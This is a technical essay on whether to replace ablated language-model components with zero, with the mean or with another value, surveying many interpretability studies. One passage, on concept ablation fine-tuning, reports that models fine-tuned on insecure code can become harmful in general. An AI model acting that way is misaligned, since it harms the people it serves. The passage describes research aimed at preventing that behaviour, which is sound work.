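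### What the erasure experiments found

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (such as noun or verb) from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted the edits one layer at a time because each edit alters the activations in later layers. They compared the results with SAL, an orthogonal projection that adds no constant and does not adjust for correlations, and with a control that projected out the same number of random directions. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text.

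| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |

SAL erases the same linear information as LEACE but did far more damage in every model. Belrose and colleagues point out that a researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the missing constant, because SAL also ignores correlations. Testing a version of SAL that preserved the mean would separate the two effects.

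The random control shows that counting standard deviations can mislead. Linear projection sets the component along a direction to zero, so the control also removed the mean's component along each random direction, yet the larger models' behavior hardly changed. A few random directions contain little of a mean vector with thousands of entries, and later layers may also be insensitive to most of those directions.

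### When the mean carries the concept

A drawback of keeping the mean is that the mean may express the concept. Suppose a coordinate for positive sentiment is 0 on neutral texts and 10 on positive ones, and D is 80% positive reviews and 20% neutral texts. The mean is then 8. After the mean-preserving edit, later layers receive an 8 on every text, so they process a neutral instruction manual much as they would a favourable review. Zeroing the coordinate would instead give every text the neutral value.

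LEACE does the same, because it also keeps the mean. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee concerns only telling texts apart. Every text now has the same coordinate, so no classifier can use it to tell which ones were positive, but later layers can still respond to the shared value. The smallest edit also keeps the default. Setting the coordinate to its mean gives an average squared change of 16, compared with 80 for setting it to zero.

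Part of the problem comes from the make-up of D, and a researcher can correct that part. If a gender coordinate is 7 for men and 9 for women, and 90% of the biographies in D describe men, the mean is 7.2, which is much closer to the value for men. The average of the two class means is 8, regardless of how many biographies are in each class. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) centres its activations on an average of class means.

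Balancing the classes would not help with sentiment, where the midpoint of 5 is still fairly positive. There the researcher could use a reference mean μ₀, taken only over texts that lack the concept:

h − v(v·(h − μ₀))

This edit sets the coordinate to its usual value when the concept is absent, and it erases the concept as thoroughly as the other versions do. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses a related reference when it extracts concept directions, subtracting the average activation over 100 baseline words.

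In the sentiment example, μ₀ gives a coordinate of 0, so directional ablation is correct, but only because we assumed that neutral texts sit at zero. In a model whose activations share a large offset, texts without the concept have the offset too. For example, an adverb has no grammatical number, but its coordinate along the number direction would probably be much closer to 8 than to 0.

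## Where zero is a natural or defensible value

Zero is a natural value for some units in a transformer, such as ReLU neurons, which output zero when inactive. Nothing about the residual stream guarantees that zero is neutral there, so zeroing a sentiment coordinate is right only if neutral texts have a value of zero on it. Zero may also be correct for any part of the model, even one that never outputs zero, if the question is how the model behaves with that part removed.

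### ReLU neurons and unselected experts

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, counted the zeros in two language models that use squared ReLU, which applies ReLU and then squares the result. In Nemotron-H 8B, 92.7% of the MLP activations were exactly zero, and the share was at least 91.8% in each of 256 batches of text. In a 162-million-parameter GPT, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) reports the same trend in a 7-billion-parameter model without explaining it.

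For a neuron like this, zero has an advantage over the mean. Suppose it outputs 10 on 7% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.7, which it never outputs. Zero ablation leaves its output unchanged on 93% of tokens, so any damage at those tokens must come from changes at other positions. Mean ablation changes its output on every token, raising it from 0 to 0.7 on that 93%.

But even when zero is a neuron's resting state, setting the neuron to zero can give the rest of the model a false signal, as it did with the question-detecting neuron. Zero is the right value for testing what the model would do if the neuron had detected nothing, but not for testing what it would do without information about whether the feature is present.

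The defence is also stronger for single neurons than for whole layers. If 7.3% of a layer's 20,000 neurons are active at a typical token, about 1,460 are on. Zeroing them all gives later layers an input they have probably never received. A few neurons may also be on for most tokens despite the low average, and zero isn't their usual value.

Most recent models don't use ReLU. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they typically have gated units with SiLU or GELU, which produce no strict zeros, although many of their activations are small enough to ignore. SiLU dips to about −0.28 for moderately negative inputs and approaches zero for very negative ones. Zero is therefore close to the value many gated units take when inactive, though they don't normally reach it exactly.

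Exact zeros occur in mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP block into many small networks and run only a few of them per token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts per block and selects four for each token, so the other 124 contribute nothing. Zeroing a selected expert's output differs from not selecting it, because the model weights the four selected experts with a softmax, which makes their weights sum to 1. If a researcher zeroes an expert with a weight of 0.4, the other three have a total weight of 0.6, which never happens in the intact model. If the researcher instead excludes that expert before selection, the model selects the next-ranked expert in its place and the four weights again sum to 1.

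### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b_dec + Σ_i f_i d_i

Each feature f_i is zero or positive, and most are zero on any given input. Zeroing feature i removes f_i d_i and leaves the decoder's bias b_dec in place. This bias can absorb what all the activations have in common, so zeroing a feature doesn't necessarily remove the mean offset of the residual stream, which is an improvement on projecting out a direction relative to the origin.

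What zero signifies still depends on the dictionary. Take the coordinate for grammatical number, which is 7 after a singular noun and 9 after a plural one. Two dictionaries reproduce it perfectly:

| | Decoder bias | Features | Result of zeroing "plural" on a plural noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | 8 | "singular" subtracts 1, "plural" adds 1 | 8 |
| One feature | 7 | "plural" adds 2 | 7 |

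Ablation gives the midpoint between singular and plural with the first dictionary, and the value for a singular noun with the second. A penalty on the number of active features would favour the second, which uses an average of half a feature per noun instead of one. A feature that is active on nearly every token is another exception, because it works like a bias and zeroing it removes a constant.

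### Heads that have little to add

An attention head's output is close to zero when the head gives nearly all its attention to a first token whose value vector is nearly zero. Researchers call such a head dormant, although attention heads have no built-in resting state.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They scored every head on every input in 12 ways and zeroed the heads that passed a threshold, so the set of zeroed heads varied by input. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they could zero 12.2% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's.

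Attention to the first token was a poor guide to which heads could be zeroed. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected heads that way, they could zero only 4.6% of them. In the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model, they could zero 1.5%, compared with 19.5% when they selected heads whose outputs were small relative to others in the same layer. They conclude that a head's attention weights can make it look dormant when its output is not. This is consistent with some sinks supplying a constant, so a sink pattern alone doesn't justify using zero.

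The 12.2% is a favourable estimate, because for each model it comes from whichever of 11 scores did best on the same test. Some of the zeroed heads also had outputs that were not close to zero. At the threshold that selected 15% of heads in the OLMo 2 model on MMLU, a head counted as inactive if the length of its average output was less than 46% of the layer's average. The models evidently tolerated losing some outputs of moderate size.

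If a head's output on an input is already near zero, zeroing it does almost nothing, and replacing it with the mean can be worse. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe earlier work on a head in Llama 2 7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text but not on GitHub code. Suppose such a head outputs 0 on prose and 10 on code, and the reference set contains equal amounts of each. Mean ablation would write 5 on every prose text, where the intact head writes 0. Zeroing the head on code would change its output, but to a value that later layers normally receive on prose.

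### Output gates and learned sinks

Some recent models give each head a direct way to output almost nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's result r_i by a gate before the output matrix:

out_i = W_O (sigmoid(W_g h_i) ⊙ r_i)

The gate lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token. They trained variants of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens:

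| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| One per number in the head's result | 0.12 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Same on every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

When the gate could approach zero in response to the input, the heads mostly stopped using the first token as a sink, but the sink returned when the gate couldn't fall below a half. This is good evidence that a near-zero output is ordinary for a gated head, but not proof, because a head could learn larger value vectors to offset a small gate. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model with one such gate per head, so the design is no longer limited to experiments.

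The gpt-oss models use a learned sink instead. Each head has a learned number b that enters the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

Here s_ij is the attention score. The model discards the share that goes to b and, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so they sum to less than one. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to multiplying ordinary attention by a gate:

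g = Σ_k exp(s_ik) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_ik)) = sigmoid(log Σ_k exp(s_ik) − b)

With b = 5 and three tokens that each score 0, g is 3/(148 + 3), or about 0.02, and the head writes almost nothing. If one of the tokens scores 8 instead, g rises to 0.95.

Gates of either kind also weaken the rewriting argument, which relies on moving a head's constant value bias into the layer's output bias. In a gated head, the value bias contributes g·W_O b_V, which varies with the input, so a fixed output bias can't replace it. For these heads, the position of zero is therefore not just an arbitrary result of where the biases are placed.

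A head that has a way to skip may not use it. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still has massive activations and still attends to the first token, particularly in its middle layers. The paper's hypothesis is that the model still gets a constant from the first token because the learned sink has no value vector and so can't supply one. If that is right, an idle head in gpt-oss can write either nothing or a constant, and zero is its resting state only when it writes nothing.

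### Networks trained with zeros

Later layers would also be adapted to zeros if they often received them during training. The most obvious source is dropout, which sets a random selection of numbers to zero at each training step, typically 10% of them, and divides the rest by 0.9 to compensate. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, so zeroing one of its heads might seem to recreate a condition from training.

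Dropping individual numbers is very different from dropping a whole head. If a head's output has 64 numbers, 10% dropout zeroes about six of them, and the result has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the original. The chance of zeroing all 64 at once is 10⁻⁶⁴. GPT-2 applies this kind of dropout after the output matrix, where each number already mixes contributions from every head in the layer.

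Dropout on attention weights, which GPT-2 also uses, comes closer to zero-ablating a head. If a head gives 98% of its attention to the first token, dropping that weight removes nearly all of the head's output, including the value bias. At a dropout rate of 10%, this happens a tenth of the time, so training does adapt later layers to a near-zero output from that head. But the drops are independent, so ten such heads would lose their outputs together only once in ten billion cases. A head that spreads its attention over many tokens would almost never lose its whole output.

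Some training methods randomly skip entire blocks, leaving the residual stream unchanged. For a model trained this way, zeroing a block reproduces a training condition, at least if the model doesn't rescale the remaining blocks.

A small ablation loss is not evidence that a model trained with zeros. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout or any form of layer skipping. When they ablated an attention layer by resampling, a later attention layer often took over part of its role, and late MLP blocks suppressed the predicted token less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2, but dropout evidently isn't required for this kind of compensation. McGrath and colleagues note that such an ablation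 would never occur in ordinary use, and they conjecture that components may occasionally break during training, as a sort of natural dropout.

Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, trained models with whole heads set to zero. Learned gates rank the heads and neurons on each input, and a mask keeps the k highest-ranked units and zeroes the rest. During training, the model has two residual streams, one with the masks and one without, and the training objective is the sum of their losses. Removing the masks after training leaves an ordinary transformer. The method produced more localized circuits in 3.6-million-parameter models that write simple children's stories.

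Later layers in these models are often exposed to zeroed heads during training, but the masks zero the units that the gates rank as least relevant to the input, whereas an ablation study usually ablates the relevant ones. Zeroing one head while leaving all the others on also matches neither stream, since one stream has every unit on and the other has only a selected few.

### Zeroing weights

Researchers sometimes zero a component's weights instead of its activations. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix at a time in five models of about 1 billion parameters. They then scored the models' writing for clinical symptoms of aphasia, which is language loss after brain damage. Zeroing attention weights produced different patterns of symptoms from zeroing MLP weights.

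Repeating some of the lesions in Gemma 3 1B with averages in place of zeros tested whether zero was responsible. The comparison covered four kinds of matrix in four layers, with 75% or 100% of the weights replaced.

| Replacement for each weight | Size relative to the weights removed | Typical difference from zeroing in KL divergence from the intact model | Agreement with zeroing on how attention and MLP damage differ (1 = identical) |
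|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole matrix | 0.002 | factor of 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Mean of the row | 0.025 | factor of 1.17 | 0.38 |
| Mean of the column | 0.049 | factor of 1.55 | 0.40 |

Replacing weights with the matrix mean disturbed the predictions almost exactly as much as zeroing them, because the mean was about one five-hundredth the size of a typical weight. The effects of using row or column means matched those of zeroing less closely, especially in the text the models wrote.

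So zero is typical of a weight in these matrices, but that doesn't make it typical of an activation. Suppose a unit has weights of 1 and −1, which average zero, and its inputs average 3 and −2. Its mean activation is 3 + 2 = 5. Weights centred on zero can produce a large mean activation because the inputs have nonzero means. Filling a matrix with its mean also differs from mean ablation, because the matrix still outputs a scaled sum of the input's entries, which varies with the text. Roll and colleagues treat a lesion as a stress test of the model's behaviour, not as a measurement of what the component normally does.

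### Questions about a model without the part

Pruning is the clearest case where zero is the right value, as long as the engineer simply deletes the component. If the engineer also folds the component's mean output into a bias, mean ablation, not zero ablation, predicts how the pruned model will perform.

Zero is also a natural value for asking what it would take to rebuild a behaviour from nothing, but only if constants are among the things to be rebuilt. Under mean ablation, the parts outside a proposed circuit keep supplying constants, which may contain some of the answer. In the earlier example where every text contained a question, the question-detecting neuron had a mean of 6. A circuit could omit the neuron and still predict "Yes", because the ablation supplied the 6. Under zero ablation, the circuit would have to include the neuron. If biases don't count as something to be rebuilt,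 optimal ablation fits the question better, because someone building a network from nothing could also give it a bias of 6.

Interpretability researchers have debated online whether a clear enough question always determines which ablation to use. One proposal uses zero ablation when the goal is to rebuild a behaviour, and treats mean ablation as a substitute for resampling that needs less computation. Resampling, on this view, approximates the model's expected behaviour over a set of inputs. The objection was that inserting a resampled value takes no more computation than inserting a mean, and pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer. The proposal was about averaging the output over many resamplings, while the objection was about a single one. If f is the model's output, x the part under study and y the ablated activations, mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), a single resampling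 computes f(x, y) for one draw, and averaging over many draws estimates E[f(x, y)]. The values f(x, E[y]) and E[f(x, y)] are equal when f is linear in y but can differ widely when it isn't.

Miller and colleagues hold that the choice of ablation determines the task a circuit has to perform. On this view, the question "Does this head matter?" is too vague to determine which ablation to use, and anyone who uses zero by default is asking what happens when the head is removed, whether they mean to or not.

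Researchers who zero heads often do state a question that zeroing can answer. Kadem and Zheng call zeroing a "clear test of necessity". Park and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a group of heads is completely turned off, and they treat a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the group under complete removal. That is a fair description of what zeroing shows, since a group can be necessary in this sense even if the model needs only the constant part of its output.

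Park and colleagues' other reason for preferring zero is weaker. They found it hard to choose a reference set for the mean because mathematics problems vary so much in length and content. In a pilot on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean-ablating either five "reasoning" heads or five heads from the base model's circuit lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark from about 60 to about 50. They took this as a sign that mean ablation distinguishes poorly between groups of heads, but it could equally mean that the two groups matter about the same amount. In their main results for the same model and benchmark, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing the base-model heads lowered it to 53.0. These drops of about 7 and 13 points are not clearly more severe than the pilot's drop of about 10, although the groups may not have been identical. A mean-ablation result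 would have been most useful for the heads identified on trivia questions, whose removal took the score to 0, but the pilot left them out.

Some fine-tuning work defends zero on the grounds that the choice of constant hardly matters, because any constant blocks the causal path. Concept ablation fine-tuning trains a model on new data while trying to stop it from learning an unwanted behaviour through a chosen direction v. For example, models trained to write insecure code can become harmful in general, and the method tries to prevent this. During training, it removes the coordinate of the activation h along v, setting it to zero. Its developers accept that zero is arbitrary but say it is good enough. If the coordinate is fixed at any constant c, the loss no longer depends on v·h, so the gradient through that coordinate is zero.

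This is correct for the gradient, but the value of c also affects the model's output during training, and therefore what the model still has to learn. If c happens to push the output towards the unwanted behaviour, training pushes the weights less in that direction. The developers tested the two effects separately in a Qwen model and a Mistral model. With the altered activations but normal gradients, one model did almost as well as with the full method, while the other showed no benefit. In the second model, blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. The choice of zero is probably harmless in the second model, but it may be part of why the method works in the first. Repeating the training with the mean in place of zero would test this.

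## How often the choice of zero changes a finding

A researcher who doubts a zero-ablation result can repeat the experiment with another replacement value. Such comparisons have given mixed results. On the name-picking task in GPT-2 small, the choice of value changed both the size of the performance losses and the ranking of components. Pochinkov and colleagues, however, found that zero, the mean and the most common value did similar damage in Mistral 7B. More recent results are just as mixed. These comparisons aren't a random sample of ablation studies, so they can't show how often the choice changes a finding, but they indicate which findings depend on it.

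### Conclusions that changed

The sharpest reversal comes from a hobbyist's 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B. The hobbyist studied one feature, from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 12, that responds when a word or phrase appears for the second time. They ran the model on 2,000 sequences in which a token repeated after a short gap, ablated the attention heads of layer 12 one at a time, and recorded the change in the feature's activation.

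| Ablated head | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the main source of the feature under zero ablation, but no head in the table does under mean ablation. This is probably because head 3 writes a constant that the feature responds to. If the feature's average activation is 10 and the head's mean output supplies 5.7 of that, zeroing the head lowers the average to 4.3, while mean ablation leaves it at 10.

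The mean-ablation result doesn't rule out a role for head 3, though. When a feature depends linearly on a head's output, replacing that output with its average over some tokens cannot change the feature's average over the same tokens. Every test sequence contained a repeat. If the experimenter averaged over the repeated tokens only, the mean would still contain the signal from a head that detects repeats, as it did for the question-detecting neuron when every text contained a question. A better test would average over sequences with and without repeats, then measure how well the feature still distinguishes the two kinds. The numbers also come from a single run on one layer.

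Zeroing can also make a circuit look larger. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 small predicts the last letter of a three-letter acronym, such as the O in CEO. They worked backwards from the last layer and permanently removed each component whose ablation raised the KL divergence from the intact model by less than a threshold. At the same threshold, they generally kept more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

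With mean ablation, the model could be cut down to two attention heads and all its MLP blocks and still get every validation example right. This removed 33% of its parameters, not counting the embeddings. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once more than about 20% of the parameters were removed. If heads made up all of that 20%, that is about 86 of the model's 144 heads, compared with 142 removed under mean ablation. Results also varied more with zero ablation, as runs with the same threshold could produce models of different sizes and accuracies.

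García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that zeros are more likely to push later components off-distribution. Losing so many mean offsets could have that effect. But the mean constants that replace the heads may also do part of the task. They are computed from the task's own prompts, so they can carry anything the acronym prompts share, such as the expectation of a capital letter. Two heads plus 142 constants fitted to acronyms therefore make a good compressed model, but they don't show that the other heads are irrelevant to writing acronyms.

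In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), the replacement value decided which group of heads looked most sufficient for sentiment classification. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues looked for the heads that two small Llama models use to label texts in Indonesian and four related languages as positive, negative or neutral. They scored each head by how far its output pushed towards the correct label, and built a circuit from high-scoring heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the circuit had about 53 of 672 heads. They compared it with equally large groups of heads with scores near zero, heads with negative scores, and heads chosen at random from outside the circuit.

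The table gives averages over the five languages for the larger model. "Accuracy kept" is the share of the intact model's accuracy that remains when every head outside the group is ablated. "Accuracy lost" is the share that disappears when the group is ablated.

| Group of heads | Kept, mean | Kept, zero | Lost, mean | Lost, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 90.9% | 64.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
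| Scores near zero | 62.1% | 69.9% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Negative scores | 61.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% | 9.0% |
| Random | 62.2% | 52.0% | 3.1% | −1.8% |

The circuit keeps far more accuracy than any other group under mean ablation, but the heads with scores near zero do better than it under zero ablation. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the circuit stays ahead under both methods, but its lead over random heads shrinks from 27 percentage points with mean ablation to 2 with zero ablation. Removing the circuit does the most damage under both methods, so Nur'aini and colleagues consider removal the more informative test.

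They describe zero ablation as harsher, which fits the circuit's results when they ablated more than 600 other heads. But it doesn't fit the last two columns, where zeroing the circuit lowers accuracy about half as much as replacing it with means. Chance accuracy also complicates the comparison. If the three labels are equally common and the intact model is right on 45% of texts, a model that always gives the same answer keeps 74% of the intact accuracy. Some of the figures around 60% or 70% may therefore come from models whose answers no longer depend on the text.

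### Conclusions that held

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematics. They zeroed random subsets of its 1,024 heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and estimated each head's effect by regression. They then ablated the five heads with the largest estimated effects. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with standard deviations across repeated runs. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and the last column averages four general benchmarks.

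| | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

Mean ablation does about nine-tenths as much damage as zeroing, and the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6 points. Bair and colleagues selected the heads by zeroing, so repeating the ablation with the mean tests whether those heads mattered only for their constant outputs. Such heads would have passed the selection, but ablating them with the mean would have done little damage.

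The two ablations were likely to agree on these heads. Two of the heads account for most of the effect, and earlier research had found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Their useful output must vary with the numbers, so it is part of δ(x), which both ablations remove.

A few heads in the first two layers, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads, look different. Zeroing just one of them lowered the model's average mathematics score by 81 points and its general score by 38, and the model often repeated a single sentence on word problems. Another universal head attends overwhelmingly to the first token, which is a common source of constant output. The comparison in the table omits these heads, although mean ablation would be most informative for them.

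The broadest agreement between zero and mean ablation comes from Li and Subramani, who repeated their main experiments with the mean. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, name-picking and science questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Some circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP blocks, others of single MLP neurons. They ranked units with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and each circuit contained the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of a task's examples. They ablated each circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. They computed the mean separately for each token position, over altered prompts from the task they were testing.

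This gave 180 pairs of accuracy drops for each kind of circuit. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 whether the ranking method was EAP-IG or RelP. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. The main conclusions held under both kinds of ablation. Ablating a circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowers accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the circuit's own task, while ablating a neuron circuit has a more specific effect.

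The 0.97 correlation may be partly due to damage so severe that the replacement value no longer matters. In Gemma 2 2B, the components that EAP-IG ranked highest included, on average, 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. A model without those blocks will probably fail whatever replaces them. If two ablations both reduce accuracy to zero on tasks where the intact model scores 100%, 80% and 60%, the drops are 100, 80 and 60 points under each, and the correlation is 1. That correlation would not show whether the two methods agree on smaller ablations. But severe damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because RelP's circuits contained more heads and also reached 0.97.

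### Does a mean near zero explain the agreement?

When zero ablation and mean ablation give the same result, the obvious explanation is that the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* offers the most direct evidence. The researchers used 67 sets of sentence pairs, each testing one grammatical rule. For each rule, they found the 1% of entries in the residual stream whose size differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated these entries and measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence in held-out pairs.

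| Model family | Correlation between drops under zero and mean ablation |
|---|---|
| Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.988 to 0.999 |
| Gemma | 0.766 |
| GPT-2 | 0.541 |

In the top five families, the mean activation was between about 0.00001 and 0.0001 in magnitude. In GPT-2, it often differed significantly from zero. The paper does not explain Gemma's intermediate correlation.

The result is less informative than it looks, because mean ablation here set every ablated unit to the same value, the average over all units in all layers. If one unit is always near 5 and another always near −5, that average is about 0, so both units are set to about 0, as in zero ablation. Ordinary mean ablation would set them to about 5 and −5. In the five families with high correlations, the researchers were therefore comparing two nearly identical interventions.

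In the syntactic-agreement study, the choice of replacement value affected the random controls much more than the selected units. On average over the seven models, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points with zero and 7.88 with the overall mean, while ablating random units lowered it by 1.68 points with zero and 5.82 with the mean. The gap between selected and random units thus fell from 5.9 points to 2.1. In five of the models, the replacement value hardly changed between the two methods, so GPT-2 and Gemma must account for nearly all of the extra accuracy loss in the controls, about 14 points each if they shared it equally. Some of the disagreement in those two models may therefore come from a poorly chosen mean rather than from zero.

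Other studies only partly fit the explanation. The attention neurons that Pochinkov and colleagues ablated in Mistral fit it, since most had means near zero. GPT-2 also fits, since it has nonzero means and the choice mattered for both name-picking and the acronym circuit. But the Llama results are inconsistent. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was among the models with near-perfect correlations in the grammar experiment, yet the reversal in the sentiment study occurred in an instruction-tuned version of the same model.

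Li and Subramani also report results for each model, and the table shows those for neuron circuits found with RelP. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of random neurons, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more points performance on a task drops when its own circuit is ablated than when another task's is.

| Model | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
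|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 17.9 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.50 | 0.47 | 34.0 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.39 | 17.5 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.49 | 0.36 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 36.7 | 36.3 |

Agreement is closest in Qwen3 4B, even though the larger Qwen3-8B has one of the largest measured offsets in its residual stream. Li and Subramani ablated the neurons that write to the residual stream, and a large offset in the stream evidently doesn't imply a large offset in those neurons. The two Llama models differ most in necessity.

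So the explanation probably holds for an individual unit's mean, but not for a whole model family. If a unit's mean is close to zero relative to its spread, zero and mean ablation must give similar results, but they may also agree when the mean is far from zero. Later layers may be insensitive to the constant, or most of the effect may come from losing the unit's information, which both methods remove.

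### The number of units and the measure of damage

Offsets that point the same way add up faster than independent variation, as in the sum of 100 GELU neurons. If each head's offset is 0.2 of its standard deviation, the total offset is 0.4 standard deviations of the combined output for 5 heads and 2.4 for 142. This fits the finding that zero ablation agreed with other methods on five mathematics heads but disagreed when researchers ablated most of the heads in GPT-2 small or in the sentiment models.

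Li and Subramani's neuron circuits follow the same pattern. When they kept only neurons that ranked highly on at least 75% of examples, the circuits shrank by a factor of 5 to 10. The correlation between the effects of zero and mean ablation rose from 0.86 to 0.98 with EAP-IG and from 0.80 to 0.97 with RelP. However, ablating a smaller circuit also does less damage, so the correlation may have risen partly because neither ablation had much effect on many of the pairs.

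It is harder to tell whether the size of each unit matters. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks gave higher correlations than neuron circuits, but they contained tens of units instead of hundreds or thousands. To isolate the effect of unit size, a researcher would have to ablate the same share of the model in each case.

The measure of damage also matters. The experiment on Gemma-2-2B involved only one head at a time, yet it produced the largest reversal, perhaps because it measured an internal feature that a constant can shift directly. Accuracy is much less sensitive to the choice of zero. Suppose the correct answer leads its only rival by 3 logits, and that ablating a component reduces the lead to 0.5 with zero and to 2.5 with the mean. Accuracy doesn't change, because the answer is correct in both cases, but the probability of the correct answer falls from 95% to 62% with zero and only to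 92% with the mean. Zero and mean ablation can therefore give the same accuracy but different estimates of how much the component contributes.

### What a high correlation can hide

A high correlation over many components is compatible with a reversal for the one that interests the researcher. Suppose six heads have these effects:

| Head | Accuracy lost, zero | Accuracy lost, mean |
|---|---|---|
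| A | 60 | 57 |
| B | 40 | 37 |
| C | 20 | 21 |
| D | 10 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 6 |
| F | 3 | 9 |

The correlation is 0.97 because heads A and B dominate it. But head D is the fourth most important under zero ablation and the least important under mean ablation, so a researcher studying it would reach opposite conclusions from the two methods. Reporting only the correlation would make the methods look interchangeable.

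Correlations also ignore the overall size of the effects. If mean ablation did exactly half as much damage as zero ablation everywhere, the correlation would still be 1. Totals can hide differences between individual heads. Ablating the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B together lowers accuracy by about the same amount under both methods, but one head could matter more under zero ablation and another more under mean ablation.

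### What to check before trusting a zero-ablation result

A reader can first check how many standard deviations the component's mean is from zero on the tokens where the researcher ablated it. For the neuron that outputs 3, 4, 5 or 8 equally often, zero is 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. For a neuron that averages 0.1 with the same spread, setting the output to zero is almost the same as setting it to the mean.

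An overall ratio for a vector can hide a large offset in the one direction that matters to a finding. Suppose a head's output has 64 independent entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them has a mean of 3 while the others average zero. The mean accounts for only 12% of the vector's average squared length. But if a later feature uses only that entry, zeroing the head moves the feature's input by 3 standard deviations. So it is better to measure the offset along the direction the claim is about, such as the difference between two answers' unembedding rows. If the researcher ablated a group of components, the relevant offset is that of their summed output.

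A large offset doesn't make the result wrong, which is why the other check is a second type of ablation. Mean ablation is the cheapest option, and comparing it with zero separates several possibilities:

| Damage from zero | Damage from the mean | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Later layers use the part of the output that varies with the input |
| Large | Small | Later layers need the constant, or the mean still contains the signal because every reference text has the property under study |
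| Small | Large | Zero is close to the component's resting state, or the mean is misleading |
| Small | Small | The component matters little for this measure, or other components compensate |

When zero and mean ablation give different results, resampling or a different reference set can help decide between the interpretations. Park and colleagues prefer zeroing for their reasoning benchmarks, but they still consider mean ablation valid and often preferable in controlled settings such as name-picking, where a well-matched reference set is available.

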